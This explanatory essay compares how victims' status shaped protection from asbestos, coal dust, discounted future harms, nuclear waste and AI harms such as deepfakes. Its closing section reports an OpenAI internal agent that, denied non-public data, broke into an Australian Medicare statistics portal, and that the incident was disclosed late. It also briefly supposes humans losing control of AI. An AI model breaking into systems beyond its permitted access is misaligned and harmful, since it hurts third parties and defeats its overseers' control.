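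American firms faced no such law and tried to prevent one from becoming necessary. In 1929 Anna Pirskowski sued Johns-Manville. The podcast episode *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better* recounts that the company settled with her and ten other workers for $30,000, on condition that their lawyer never bring another such case. When Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the insurer Metropolitan Life, found scarring in 87% of long-serving workers, Johns-Manville's lawyers saw the draft of his study and asked for changes before it was published in 1935.

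That year the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to print an article on asbestosis. Simpson consulted Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's lawyer. Simpson wrote, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", in a letter that the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* dates to 1 October 1935. Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. The letters came out in a lawsuit in the 1970s, and the judge saw in them "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to downplay" the danger, for fear of more lawsuits, according to a 1978 news report republished by Common Dreams (2024).

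Several asbestos companies then paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State for animal experiments, and kept the right to decide what it published. In 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, told them that nine of eleven mice that had breathed asbestos had lung tumours. He warned that the experiment was not a proper test of cancer, and died in 1946 before he could run a better one. Letters in the online archive ToxicDocs show that in October 1948 an executive at another asbestos company thanked Brown, in confidence, for a copy of the laboratory's report and of Brown's comments, and that a year later people were still asking Brown when the report would appear. The version the laboratory published in 1951 did not mention the tumours.

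The bluntest evidence of motive is testimony from Charles Roemer, who had worked for a smaller asbestos firm, Unarco. He described a meeting in the early 1940s at which one of the Browns called Unarco foolish for telling sick employees that they had asbestosis. Roemer asked whether Johns-Manville would let its workers go on until they dropped dead. Baron & Budd, a law firm that represents asbestos victims, quotes the reply as "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." Roemer was recalling the conversation some forty years later, so the exact words deserve little weight. A 1949 memo is stronger evidence. In it, Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor, advised against telling men whose X-rays showed early asbestosis while they could still work, so that "the Company can benefit by his many years of experience".

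These papers support the cost version of the claim. The executives discussed publicity, lawsuits and compensation, and they expected all three to cost more if the dangers became known. The papers cannot show how the executives would have treated richer workers, because hardly any rich people worked with asbestos.

### The insulators' union

By 1960 researchers had linked asbestos to cancer. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 lung cancer deaths among 113 long-serving men at a Rochdale asbestos factory, where fewer than one was expected. In 1960 Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa, nearly all linked to asbestos mines. Some of the patients had never worked in a mine but had lived near one, often as children.

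Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, studied men who installed insulation in buildings and handled asbestos only part of the time. With Jacob Churg and E. Cuyler Hammond, Selikoff took the 632 men who had been on the rolls of the union's New York and New Jersey branches at the end of 1942, traced them through 1962, and compared their deaths with those expected among American men of the same ages. By the end every man had at least 20 years behind him, so the study avoided the shipyard investigators' mistake. Their paper, *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), reported 255 deaths, including these:

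| Cause of death | Deaths | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the lung or its lining | 45 | 6.6 |
| Cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum | 29 | 9.4 |
| All other cancers | 21 | 20.5 |

Twelve more men died of asbestosis. The last row of the table is a useful check because the other cancers should also have risen if the insulators had simply been less healthy than other men, or if their doctors had been quicker to write "cancer" on death certificates.

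The insulators' union made the study possible by keeping a list of its members. Researchers could not have followed casual labourers, or families who breathed dust from workers' clothes, in the same way. Miners' unions seem to have reduced deaths by acting on visible dangers, but the insulators' union first had to help show that asbestos was dangerous.

Johns-Manville began putting a mild warning on some packages in 1964, but American asbestos use kept growing. It had risen from under 200,000 tonnes in 1930 to about 660,000 in 1950, and it peaked at about 800,000 in 1973, nine years after Selikoff's paper.

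### Forecasting deaths from birth cohorts

Epidemiologists can estimate future deaths from past exposures because the delay between exposure and disease is long and fairly regular. Julian Peto and colleagues did this for Britain in 1995 and for western Europe in *The European mesothelioma epidemic* (1999).

The model calculates a group of men's death rate from mesothelioma by multiplying two numbers. One depends on the men's age and the other on their birth year, which stands in for how much asbestos their generation was exposed to at work. Suppose men born in 1945 die of mesothelioma in their late forties at twice the rate of men born in 1935 at the same age. Under the model, this ratio stays the same as both groups age. If the older men die at a rate of 200 per million a year in their early sixties, the forecast for the younger men at that age is 400 per million.

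The European study fitted this model to deaths from cancer of the lung's lining in six countries between 1970 and 1989, then checked it against deaths in 1990–94. It forecast that male mesothelioma deaths in western Europe would rise from 5,000 in 1998 to about 9,000 in 2018 and total a quarter of a million over 35 years. Men born around 1945–50 faced the highest risk, about 1 in 150.

The British forecast was right about when deaths would peak but overestimated how many there would be. It predicted a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 male deaths a year around 2020, but deaths levelled off in the 2010s at a little over 2,000 a year. For Europe, Pelucchi and colleagues found in 2004 that deaths in the late 1990s were already below the forecast. The model was least reliable for the youngest men, because few of them had died when Peto's team fitted it and a small error in their ratio grows with every later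 decade. Their exposure also turned out to be lower than the model implied.

Even the lower figures mean that employers' decisions before about 1980 largely determined how many people would die up to 2030. By the time the deaths were numerous enough to cause alarm, spending on dust control could no longer prevent most of those still to come.

### Who paid, and whether it came too late

Workers' compensation laws barred most victims from suing their employers, so they sued the manufacturers. Clarence Borel, a Texas insulator, died before his case ended. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict that the manufacturers should have warned him. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, credits the decision with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. Letters like Simpson's then helped plaintiffs answer the defence that nobody had known of the danger.

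Johns-Manville was still solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, but it faced 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. Under the plan that took effect in 1988, a trust took over the claims in return for cash, bonds and a large block of the company's shares. The trust ran short of money within about two years. Since 1995 it has paid only part of each claim's agreed value, about 5% in recent years. Other companies copied the arrangement after Congress wrote it into bankruptcy law in 1994. GAO counted 60 such trusts by 2011, with $37bn in assets.

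RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 Americans had made asbestos claims by the end of 2002, at a cost of $70bn. Claimants kept 42% of the money, an average of about $40,000 each, and most of the rest went to lawyers on both sides. Insurers and the firms' later shareholders provided much of the money. As the main asbestos firms went bankrupt, plaintiffs sued companies that had played a smaller part. Simpson and Brown, who had left their firms long before this, never paid anything.

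Liability came too late to protect anyone who breathed asbestos dust before 1970, but it seems to have mattered more afterwards. American use of asbestos fell by more than nine-tenths between 1973 and 1990 without an effective national ban. Japan, where few victims sued, still used close to 300,000 tonnes in 1990, several times as much as the United States, although it had half the population. Lawsuits are not the only possible reason for the difference, since American regulators also limited dust at work from 1971 and banned most spraying of asbestos insulation in 1973. But Japan banned spraying in 1975, and its asbestos use stayed high for another fifteen years. The comparison suggests that manufacturers respond to liability they can foresee, even if they won't have to pay for decades.

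The same delay has made criminal prosecution difficult. At Casale Monferrato in northern Italy, the Eternit company made asbestos cement until 1986, and asbestos disease killed workers and neighbours. *Cumulative asbestos exposure and mortality from asbestos related diseases* covers 12,578 workers from 21 Italian asbestos cement plants. Of these workers, 70% had started work before 1970 and 6,626 had died, though not all from asbestos. In 2012 a court in Turin sentenced Stephan Schmidheiny, the Swiss industrialist who had run Eternit, to 16 years in prison for causing an environmental disaster, and an appeal court raised the sentence to 18. In 2014 Italy's highest court threw out the conviction because the time limit for prosecution, counted from the plant's closure, had expired, although people were still falling ill.

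Prosecutors then charged Schmidheiny over individual deaths. A court in Novara sentenced him to 12 years in 2023 for 392 of them, and an appeal court cut the sentence to nine and a half years in April 2025. Schmidheiny denies the charges and points to the money he spent on reducing dust after taking over in the 1970s. Whatever the final result, these trials began more than twenty years after the plant closed.

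### Black lung

Coal dust also scars the lungs slowly, causing a disease miners call black lung. It has contributed to more than 75,000 American deaths since 1968, while explosions with at least five victims have killed about 200 coal miners since 1969. This comparison overstates the current danger of dust, since many of the dead had breathed it decades before, when mines employed far more people. A miner who dies of black lung at 75 also loses fewer years of life than one who dies in an explosion at 25. Even so, Mazurek, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis–Associated Deaths*, counted 1,754 deaths linked to the disease from 2020 to 2023, when accidents killed about 35 coal miners.

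Britain accepted black lung as an industrial disease in 1943. The US Congress did so only in 1969, in an act that followed the Farmington explosion. The act also limited dust and provided benefits for disabled miners and their widows. The explosion helped win protection against black lung, which develops slowly, but miners' doctors and a strike had to connect the disaster to the disease.

Taxpayers paid for the first black lung benefits. Since 1978, a trust fund financed by a tax on coal has covered miners whose employers cannot pay. The tax is the same for a dusty mine as for a clean one, so it gives owners no reason to reduce dust. The tax has also not covered the fund's costs, and the fund owes the US Treasury more than $3bn, partly because of bankruptcies and underinsurance, according to Michigan Public's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026).

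Black lung receded for thirty years after the 1969 law and then returned. Researchers at NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace health, X-rayed 280 working miners in central Appalachia with at least 25 years underground and found the disease in 91 (32.5%). The rate for such miners had been 7% in 1999 and 20.6% in 2018. With a sample of 280, the true rate could be about 27% to 38% by chance, and the sample may be unrepresentative because miners choose whether to take part. But one group of clinics in south-western Virginia diagnosed 2,400 new cases in five years, so the sample alone doesn't explain the rise.

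The main cause appears to be silica, a mineral in the rock around the coal. Companies have exhausted the thickest Appalachian seams and now cut through more rock to reach thin ones. Silica dust is about 20 times as toxic as coal dust. *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners* supports this explanation. Severe black lung was ten times as common in central Appalachia as in other American coalfields, after allowing for years underground. Roof bolters, who drill into the rock overhead, had more cases of black lung than workers in any other job, though slightly fewer severe cases than operators of coal-cutting machines. All these miners worked under the same federal law, so geology, rather than who the victims were, explains much of the regional gap.

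### The silica rule

Who the victims were may matter more for the government's response. NIOSH first recommended a tighter silica limit for coal mines in 1974. OSHA adopted a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for most other industries in 2016, but MSHA, the separate agency that covers miners, did not adopt the same limit until April 2024. MSHA also required companies to sample the air and correct excessive dust.

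Mining companies accepted the limit but sued over how MSHA would enforce it. MSHA first postponed the deadline for coal mines from April to August 2025. An appeals court suspended the rule on 11 April 2025 (Federal Register, 2026), and in April 2026 MSHA extended the delay indefinitely, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

On 10 November 2026 MSHA proposed a new version of its silica rule that keeps the limit at 50 micrograms but changes the requirements for monitoring, medical checks and respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). Barab (2026) explains in *MSHA Silica Proposal* that a 21% allowance for measurement error would let dust reach about 60 micrograms before a mine broke the rule. Only samples taken by government inspectors, who generally visit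 a coal mine four times a year, could lead to a citation. Barab, who helped to run OSHA under President Obama, is a fierce critic of the proposal. MSHA says the changes are practical and will protect miners better.

Cost is a poor explanation for the delay. The advocacy report *Who Pays the Price?* by Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline (2026) gives a projected cost to the coal industry of $8.2m a year for the 2024 rule. That is less than two cents per ton of American coal. Operators are probably more concerned about having to stop production when the dust is too high. The National Mining Association also argues that today's patients inhaled the dust years or decades ago, and that 97% of recent samples met the existing silica limit. The first point is correct, but it also means nobody will see the full effect of today's dust until the 2040s.

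Drew Harris, a doctor at the Virginia clinics, told reporters that the whole country would protest if one in three schoolteachers were getting an incurable lung disease at work. He said these patients are instead rural Appalachians who "don't have a voice".

### Who organized the bans

The French case is close to a test of Harris's remark about schoolteachers. Asbestos had been killing French factory workers for decades. From 1982 to 1995 the main unions sat with manufacturers and civil servants on a committee that promoted the "controlled use" of asbestos, because their members' jobs depended on it. The campaign that succeeded began around 1994, when widows of teachers at a school in the Vosges went to court and scientists at Jussieu, a Paris university campus full of asbestos, took up the issue again. In July 1996 the government announced a ban, which took effect the following January.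 The timing favours the power version of the claim, although a national research institute also published a damning review of the evidence that July.

Elsewhere, victims with much less influence also won. In July 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast a film about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos factory for a few months as a teenager. The British government soon tightened its dust limits, and in 1985 it banned blue and brown asbestos, the most dangerous types. Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of mesothelioma, had been organizing victims since the 1970s. In Casale Monferrato, local union officials and bereaved families campaigned together, the mayor banned asbestos products in the town in 1987, and Italy followed in 1992. These victims didn't need wealth, but they did need an organizer and an audience. Their opponents were also weaker by then,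 since the Casale plant had closed and manufacturers had found substitutes for many products.

The United States is the reverse case, where prominent victims did not bring about a ban. Mesothelioma killed the actor Steve McQueen in 1980 and, in 2000, both Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, and Bruce Vento, a serving congressman. The Senate passed a ban in 2007, but a House bill named after Vento never became law. All three men died from exposure decades earlier, which a ban could no longer have prevented, and their colleagues had little reason to think they were in danger themselves.

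The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that American companies still imported. These uses were mainly filters in chlorine plants, gaskets and some vehicle brakes. Some plants have up to 12 years to comply.

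Under President Trump, the EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider parts of the rule, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. A year later, the agency's lawyers were defending the rule, as Borst (2026) reported in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. Chemical companies' associations said that the ban went too far. The steelworkers' union wanted protection for chemical workers during the phase-out, and doctors, firefighters' unions and victims' families wanted the ban to cover more types and uses. On 19 November 2026 the judges left the ban in place, dismissing every challenge because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), which a mesothelioma patient's wife co-founded, led 17 other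 petitioners in the case and has campaigned for a ban for two decades. By the time it won, the industry had shrunk to a handful of users, and the rule does not cover asbestos in existing buildings.

The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. More than 50 countries have banned asbestos, but mines, mostly in Russia, Kazakhstan and China, still produce over a million tonnes a year. Most of it goes to Asia. India, the largest importer, uses it mainly in cement roofing.

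Canada exported asbestos until 2011. By then its own builders had almost stopped using it, and Members of Parliament were paying to remove the hazard from the Parliament buildings in Ottawa while their government helped to sell it abroad. They could reply that crumbling insulation is more dangerous than new cement sheets, and mining jobs in Quebec mattered to them too. But Canada also repeatedly blocked a proposal to add chrysotile asbestos to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty under which exporters must warn importing countries and get their consent. Canada banned asbestos in 2018, but the convention works by consensus, and a few countries blocked the proposal again in 2025.

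## Protection for people not yet born

Most asbestos victims are alive when a firm exposes them, even if they fall ill decades later. People not yet born cannot refuse the job, sue, strike, vote or shop elsewhere, so a firm is likely to bear almost none of the harm it does to them. If the identity of victims determines safety spending, firms are likely to neglect this group most.

Perrow put people not yet born in a class of their own because they bear the risk and get none of the benefit. This counted heavily against nuclear power, which Perrow wanted the United States to abandon. Perrow thought that a serious reactor accident was bound to happen eventually and could do damage for generations, and that other ways of making electricity were affordable. But *Normal Accidents* leaves out routine pollution, so it does not account for the carbon dioxide from coal plants, which also harms later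 generations.

Unlike more distant generations, fetuses may soon be able to sue. In 1982 Johnson Controls, an American battery maker, barred women from jobs with heavy lead exposure unless they could prove they were infertile. Workers' compensation generally stopped employees from suing over their own lead poisoning, but it did not clearly stop a child born with brain damage from suing. The company said it wanted to protect children, but it excluded women from the jobs rather than removing the lead. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that the policy was illegal sex discrimination.

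### Votes for relief and preparedness

Governments could protect future victims where firms do not, if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters do by comparing federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 counties from 1988 to 2004. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They tracked each county over time and allowed for national swings, so a county's usual loyalties could not explain the result.

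Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness won no votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness.

Preparedness was still a very good investment. Where spending on it had been 1% higher over the previous two election cycles, damage was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47bn per cycle, so 1% more preparedness, costing $6.7m, would have prevented about $49m of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, and reached a total of about $15 for each dollar.

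The margin of error for the $7.37 estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end covers the cost. But governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. The estimate counts only property and crops, not lives.

Despite the paper's title, its tests do not show that voters were impatient. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term. They responded to relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it provided shared benefits such as debris removal.

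Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Support held up after respondents read opposing arguments. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may simply not hear about prevention, since the news doesn't cover floods that never happen. Both findings could be right, because the survey explained prevention spending before asking about it.

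Most of the people a flood defence protects are already alive and can vote. The study is therefore direct evidence about invisible benefits, but only indirect evidence about people not yet born. If politicians gain nothing by protecting voters from next year's flood, they probably gain nothing by protecting people in 2200. But the result also counts against the claim about victims, because the people neglected here were voters.

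### The price of a death in 100 years

Regulators can include future deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, but they discount those deaths. The discount rate matters only moderately for a flood defence. At 7% instead of 4%, Healy and Malhotra's $15 would fall to about $11. Over a century, the rate can determine whether the benefits exceed the costs. The table uses the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7m for preventing a death today.

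| Discount rate | Present value of preventing one death in 100 years | Deaths in 100 years that count as much as one today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.9m | 7 |
| 3% | $713,000 | 19 |
| 7% | $15,800 | 868 |

A safety measure that costs $1m now and prevents one death in 100 years passes at 2% and fails at 3%.

Economists give two main reasons for discounting. The first is that money invested today grows, so a smaller sum set aside now could pay for the same protection later. This holds only if someone sets the money aside. The second is that later generations will probably be richer, but that also implies they will be willing to pay more for safety. If the value of preventing a death grew by 1% a year, the figure at a 2% discount rate would be $5.1m instead of $1.9m. Few philosophers defend a third reason, that later lives matter less because they are later. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician,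 called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

In 2003 the White House told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%, and let them test a lower rate when a regulation affected later generations. In November 2023 President Biden's budget office lowered the main rate to 2%, mainly because the return on government bonds had fallen. President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance in January 2025.

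The official cost of carbon emissions, an estimate of the damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide, has changed even more. Much of that damage will fall on people not yet born. The figures below are in the prices officials used at the time.

| Period | Cost per ton | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Worldwide damage, 3% |
| 2017–2020 | $1 to $7 | Damage in the United States only, 7% and 3% |
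| 2021 | $51 | Worldwide damage, 3% |
| 2023 | $190 | Worldwide damage, 2%, newer climate and damage models |
| From May 2025 | Usually none | Agencies told to leave it out unless a law requires it |

The EPA's 2023 models put the social cost of carbon at $120 a ton with a discount rate of 2.5% and $340 with a rate of 1.5%, so moving the rate half a point from 2% changed the result by a third or more. The low figures of 2017–2020 came mainly from leaving out damage abroad, which cut the estimate from about $50 to $7 at the same 3% rate. Raising the rate to 7% then cut it to $1, so foreigners alive today lost more from the changes than Americans not yet born.

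### A million years at Yucca Mountain

The American rules for burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, protect people for a million years. Ordinary discounting would make nuclear waste a minor problem, because at 2% a year, the deaths of eight billion people 1,000 years from now would count for as much as about 20 deaths today.

In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write safety standards for the site consistent with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. It recommended measuring safety at that peak, provided the peak fell within the period when the rock would be stable enough to make predictions, which it estimated at about a million years.

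The EPA's 2001 rule stopped at 10,000 years instead. The agency argued that longer forecasts were too unreliable to regulate by, and noted that it used 10,000 years for other long-lived waste. The Energy Department, which would run the site, called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". Nevada and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, struck down the cutoff because it contradicted the Academy's advice, without finding that the rule was unsafe.

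The EPA's first revision of its Yucca Mountain standards, in 2005, would have allowed a radiation dose of 350 millirem a year after the first 10,000 years, according to Eureka County, Nevada. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. After public hearings, the agency lowered the limit to 100 millirem in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008).

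| Person | Most radiation allowed per year |
|---|---|
| Neighbour of Yucca Mountain, first 10,000 years | 15 millirem |
| Neighbour of Yucca Mountain, from then to 1 million years | 100 millirem |
| Member of the public near a licensed nuclear site today | 100 millirem |
| Nuclear worker today | 5,000 millirem |

The neighbour is a hypothetical person whose diet and water supply would lead to unusually high exposure. The rule also limits groundwater contamination for the first 10,000 years. For the full million years, the site has to stay within its dose limits even if somebody drills into the waste.

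The formal radiation dose limit for a person born 9,000 years from now is more than 300 times as strict as a nuclear worker's. However, workers are paid and monitored, and few come near their limit. For comparison, airline crews receive an average of about 300 millirem a year from cosmic rays.

The most distant generations still get less protection than nearer ones. By the common estimate that 100,000 millirem adds about a 5% risk of fatal cancer, a lifetime at 15 millirem a year adds a risk of about 1 in 1,900, and a lifetime at 100 millirem a year adds about 1 in 290. The Academy had noted that a single limit for all periods would fit the principle that future people should face no greater risk than we accept today. The EPA replied that there was no consensus on what people today owe distant generations or for how long, and that regulators already considered 100 millirem a year safe for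 the public.

### Why the rule was so strict

People in the distant future gained a stricter rule largely because Nevadans alive today could challenge the original one. The plaintiffs could sue only if the original rule harmed one of their members, and they relied on Ed Goedhart, who lived and worked 18 miles from the mountain. The D.C. Circuit accepted that radiation might not reach his community for thousands of years, but held that a plan to bury 70,000 tons of waste nearby was harm enough.

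Political power also explains much of the site's history. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only site to study, dropping candidates in Texas and Washington state. The speaker of the House was from Texas and its majority leader was from Washington, while Nevada had only four members of Congress. In 2007 Harry Reid of Nevada became Senate majority leader, and President Obama, who had promised to stop the project, later cut off its funding.

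Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, supported the project for its jobs, but Nevada as a whole opposed it and still does. Congress refused President Trump's requests in three successive budgets to revive the project (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In January 2026 the Energy Department invited other states to host waste sites, although Yucca Mountain is still the only place the law allows for a permanent one. That August, Nevada's senators introduced a bill to rule it out permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*).

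Nevada's opposition does not explain why the Academy's scientists, who had no stake in the state, recommended looking so far ahead. Dread of radiation may be part of the answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Rules for other poisons also suggest that radiation gets special treatment. Arsenic and mercury never decay, but the owner of a closed hazardous-waste landfill normally must look after it for only 30 years. But few people dread the hazardous waste that firms inject deep underground, and the EPA requires 10,000 years of containment for that too.

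Concern for descendants probably mattered too, since both the Academy and the EPA discussed fairness between generations at length. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same government has at times given almost no weight to the harm that carbon emissions will do to those descendants. A strict limit for the year 500,000 is also easy to accept because nobody will check whether the site meets it. The Energy Department only had to show, with computer models, that the site could be expected to comply.

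The rule has not yet protected anyone, because the site never opened. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, counts 80 places where waste is stored in pools or casks, 26 of them without a working reactor to bring in revenue. The government had promised to take the fuel away, and courts have made it pay $12.2bn for failing to do so. The waste is safe only as long as each generation keeps guarding it. An international panel of waste experts warned in 1995 that future societies might neglect such stores, so it recommended burial.

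### Offices that speak for later generations

Some governments have appointed officials to represent people who cannot vote yet. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them. A body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations must explain why, but the commissioner cannot overrule it.

The best-known case is a planned motorway around Newport, which Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, opposed. Mark Drakeford, the Welsh first minister, cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and the damage to wetlands. He said cost alone would have been reason enough, so Howe's influence is hard to measure. Wales later dropped many other road schemes, and this broader change fits the aims of the Well-being of Future Generations Act better than a single cancellation does.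 But citizens can enforce little of the law. When campaigners tried to use it against a school closure, a judge found its duties too general.

Offices with more power have not lasted. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could demand time to examine bills, but it let the post lapse after one five-year term. Hungary appointed an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then demoted the post to deputy under another ombudsman from 2012.

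In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld complaints from young people that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Within months, parliament adopted deeper cuts and moved the target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The complainants won because they expected to be alive after 2030. The judges held that the state has a duty towards future generations, but that people not yet born have no rights of their own to enforce.

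## Who is exposed to harm from AI, and who is protected

Companies that build artificial intelligence can harm people in all four of Perrow's classes, from their own workers to people not yet born. Most of the cases below date from the last few years, and lawsuits have not yet made as many of developers' files public as they did with the asbestos companies. The dates and sums are fairly reliable, but any link between a victim's status and how much care a company took is an inference.

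| Victims | Perrow's class | Example | What could return the cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who label training data | First-party | Kenyans who read descriptions of abuse | Wages, Kenyan courts |
| Users | Second-party | Teenagers who confide in a chatbot | Lawsuits, lost subscribers |
| Bystanders | Third-party | Women in faked sexual images, neighbours of a data centre | Criminal law, permits, fines |
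| Distant publics | Third-party | Australians whose health agency an AI agent broke into | Bad publicity, foreign governments |
| Later generations | Fourth-party | People born after humans lose control of AI | Almost nothing yet |

Like airline passengers, AI users can take their business elsewhere, and their families can sue. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death sued its maker, OpenAI. About a month later, the company launched parental controls. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing similar suits, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November. None of these families was powerful, so the cost of lawsuits probably explains these changes better than the victims' status does, though regulators were also pressing both companies.

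### Faked sexual images

In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of film actresses. Two years later Deeptrace, a security firm in Amsterdam, counted 14,678 faked videos online, 96% of them pornographic. On the main sites for such videos every subject was a woman, and nearly all were actresses or singers. Scarlett Johansson, one of Hollywood's best-paid actresses, said in 2018 that going to court would be useless. Virginia and California passed laws against such videos in 2019, but Congress did not.

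Ordinary women have long complained about fake sexual images of themselves. Noelle Martin, an Australian, discovered in 2012 that strangers had pasted her face into pornographic pictures. She campaigned for years, and in 2018 Australia passed a national law that covered altered images. Apps that "undress" a person in a single photograph then put millions more women and girls at risk. Euronews (2026) reports that the apps have been downloaded more than 705 million times and that 99% of incidents involved women. In autumn 2023, boys made fake nudes of their classmates at schools in Spain, New Jersey and Texas.

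Victims' influence seems to have affected how quickly platforms removed faked images of them. In January 2024, one faked picture of the singer Taylor Swift drew about 47 million views on X in the roughly 17 hours before the company removed it. X then blocked searches for her name. Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, waited almost nine months for Snapchat to remove fake nudes of her, which it did after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in. Other factors may also explain the gap, since the platforms were different and an image with 47 million views is easier to notice.

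The fate of the bills in Congress fits the elite-victim hypothesis less well. Within a week of the Swift images, senators introduced a bill to let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Cruz's bill, the Take It Down Act, grew out of Berry's case and became law in May 2025 after a House vote of 409 to 2. It made publishing such images a federal crime and required platforms, after a year, to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

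In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported finding faked sexual images of 26 members of Congress. Twenty-five were women, about one in six of the women then serving. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the House sponsor of the stalled bill, had also been a target. If legislators act on risks they face themselves, this should have helped the bill, but most members of Congress are men and faced little risk.

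In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Within weeks, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on apps that do this, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). On 7 May negotiators agreed on a ban, which has applied since 2 December.

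The ban requires some safety investment from ordinary AI companies as well as from makers of undressing apps. It covers any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The maximum fine is €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

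The growing scale of sexual deepfakes explains this history better than the victims' status does. Celebrities were the first victims, but the cases that led to a federal law came six years later. Legislators acted once a schoolboy could make these images of anyone in his class, and the EU acted after a mass-market chatbot had made millions of them. Influential people still mattered as sponsors, and Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for the Take It Down Act. The Swift images may also have made that law easier to pass, since they appeared between Berry's case and the vote. Many of the later victims were children, whom politicians of both parties wanted to protect, and hardly anyone defended the apps.

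### A flaw in cryptography and a break-in in Australia

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

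The Australian government waited much longer to hear about a break-in. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to research medical spending, without the safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

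| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | at most 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay.

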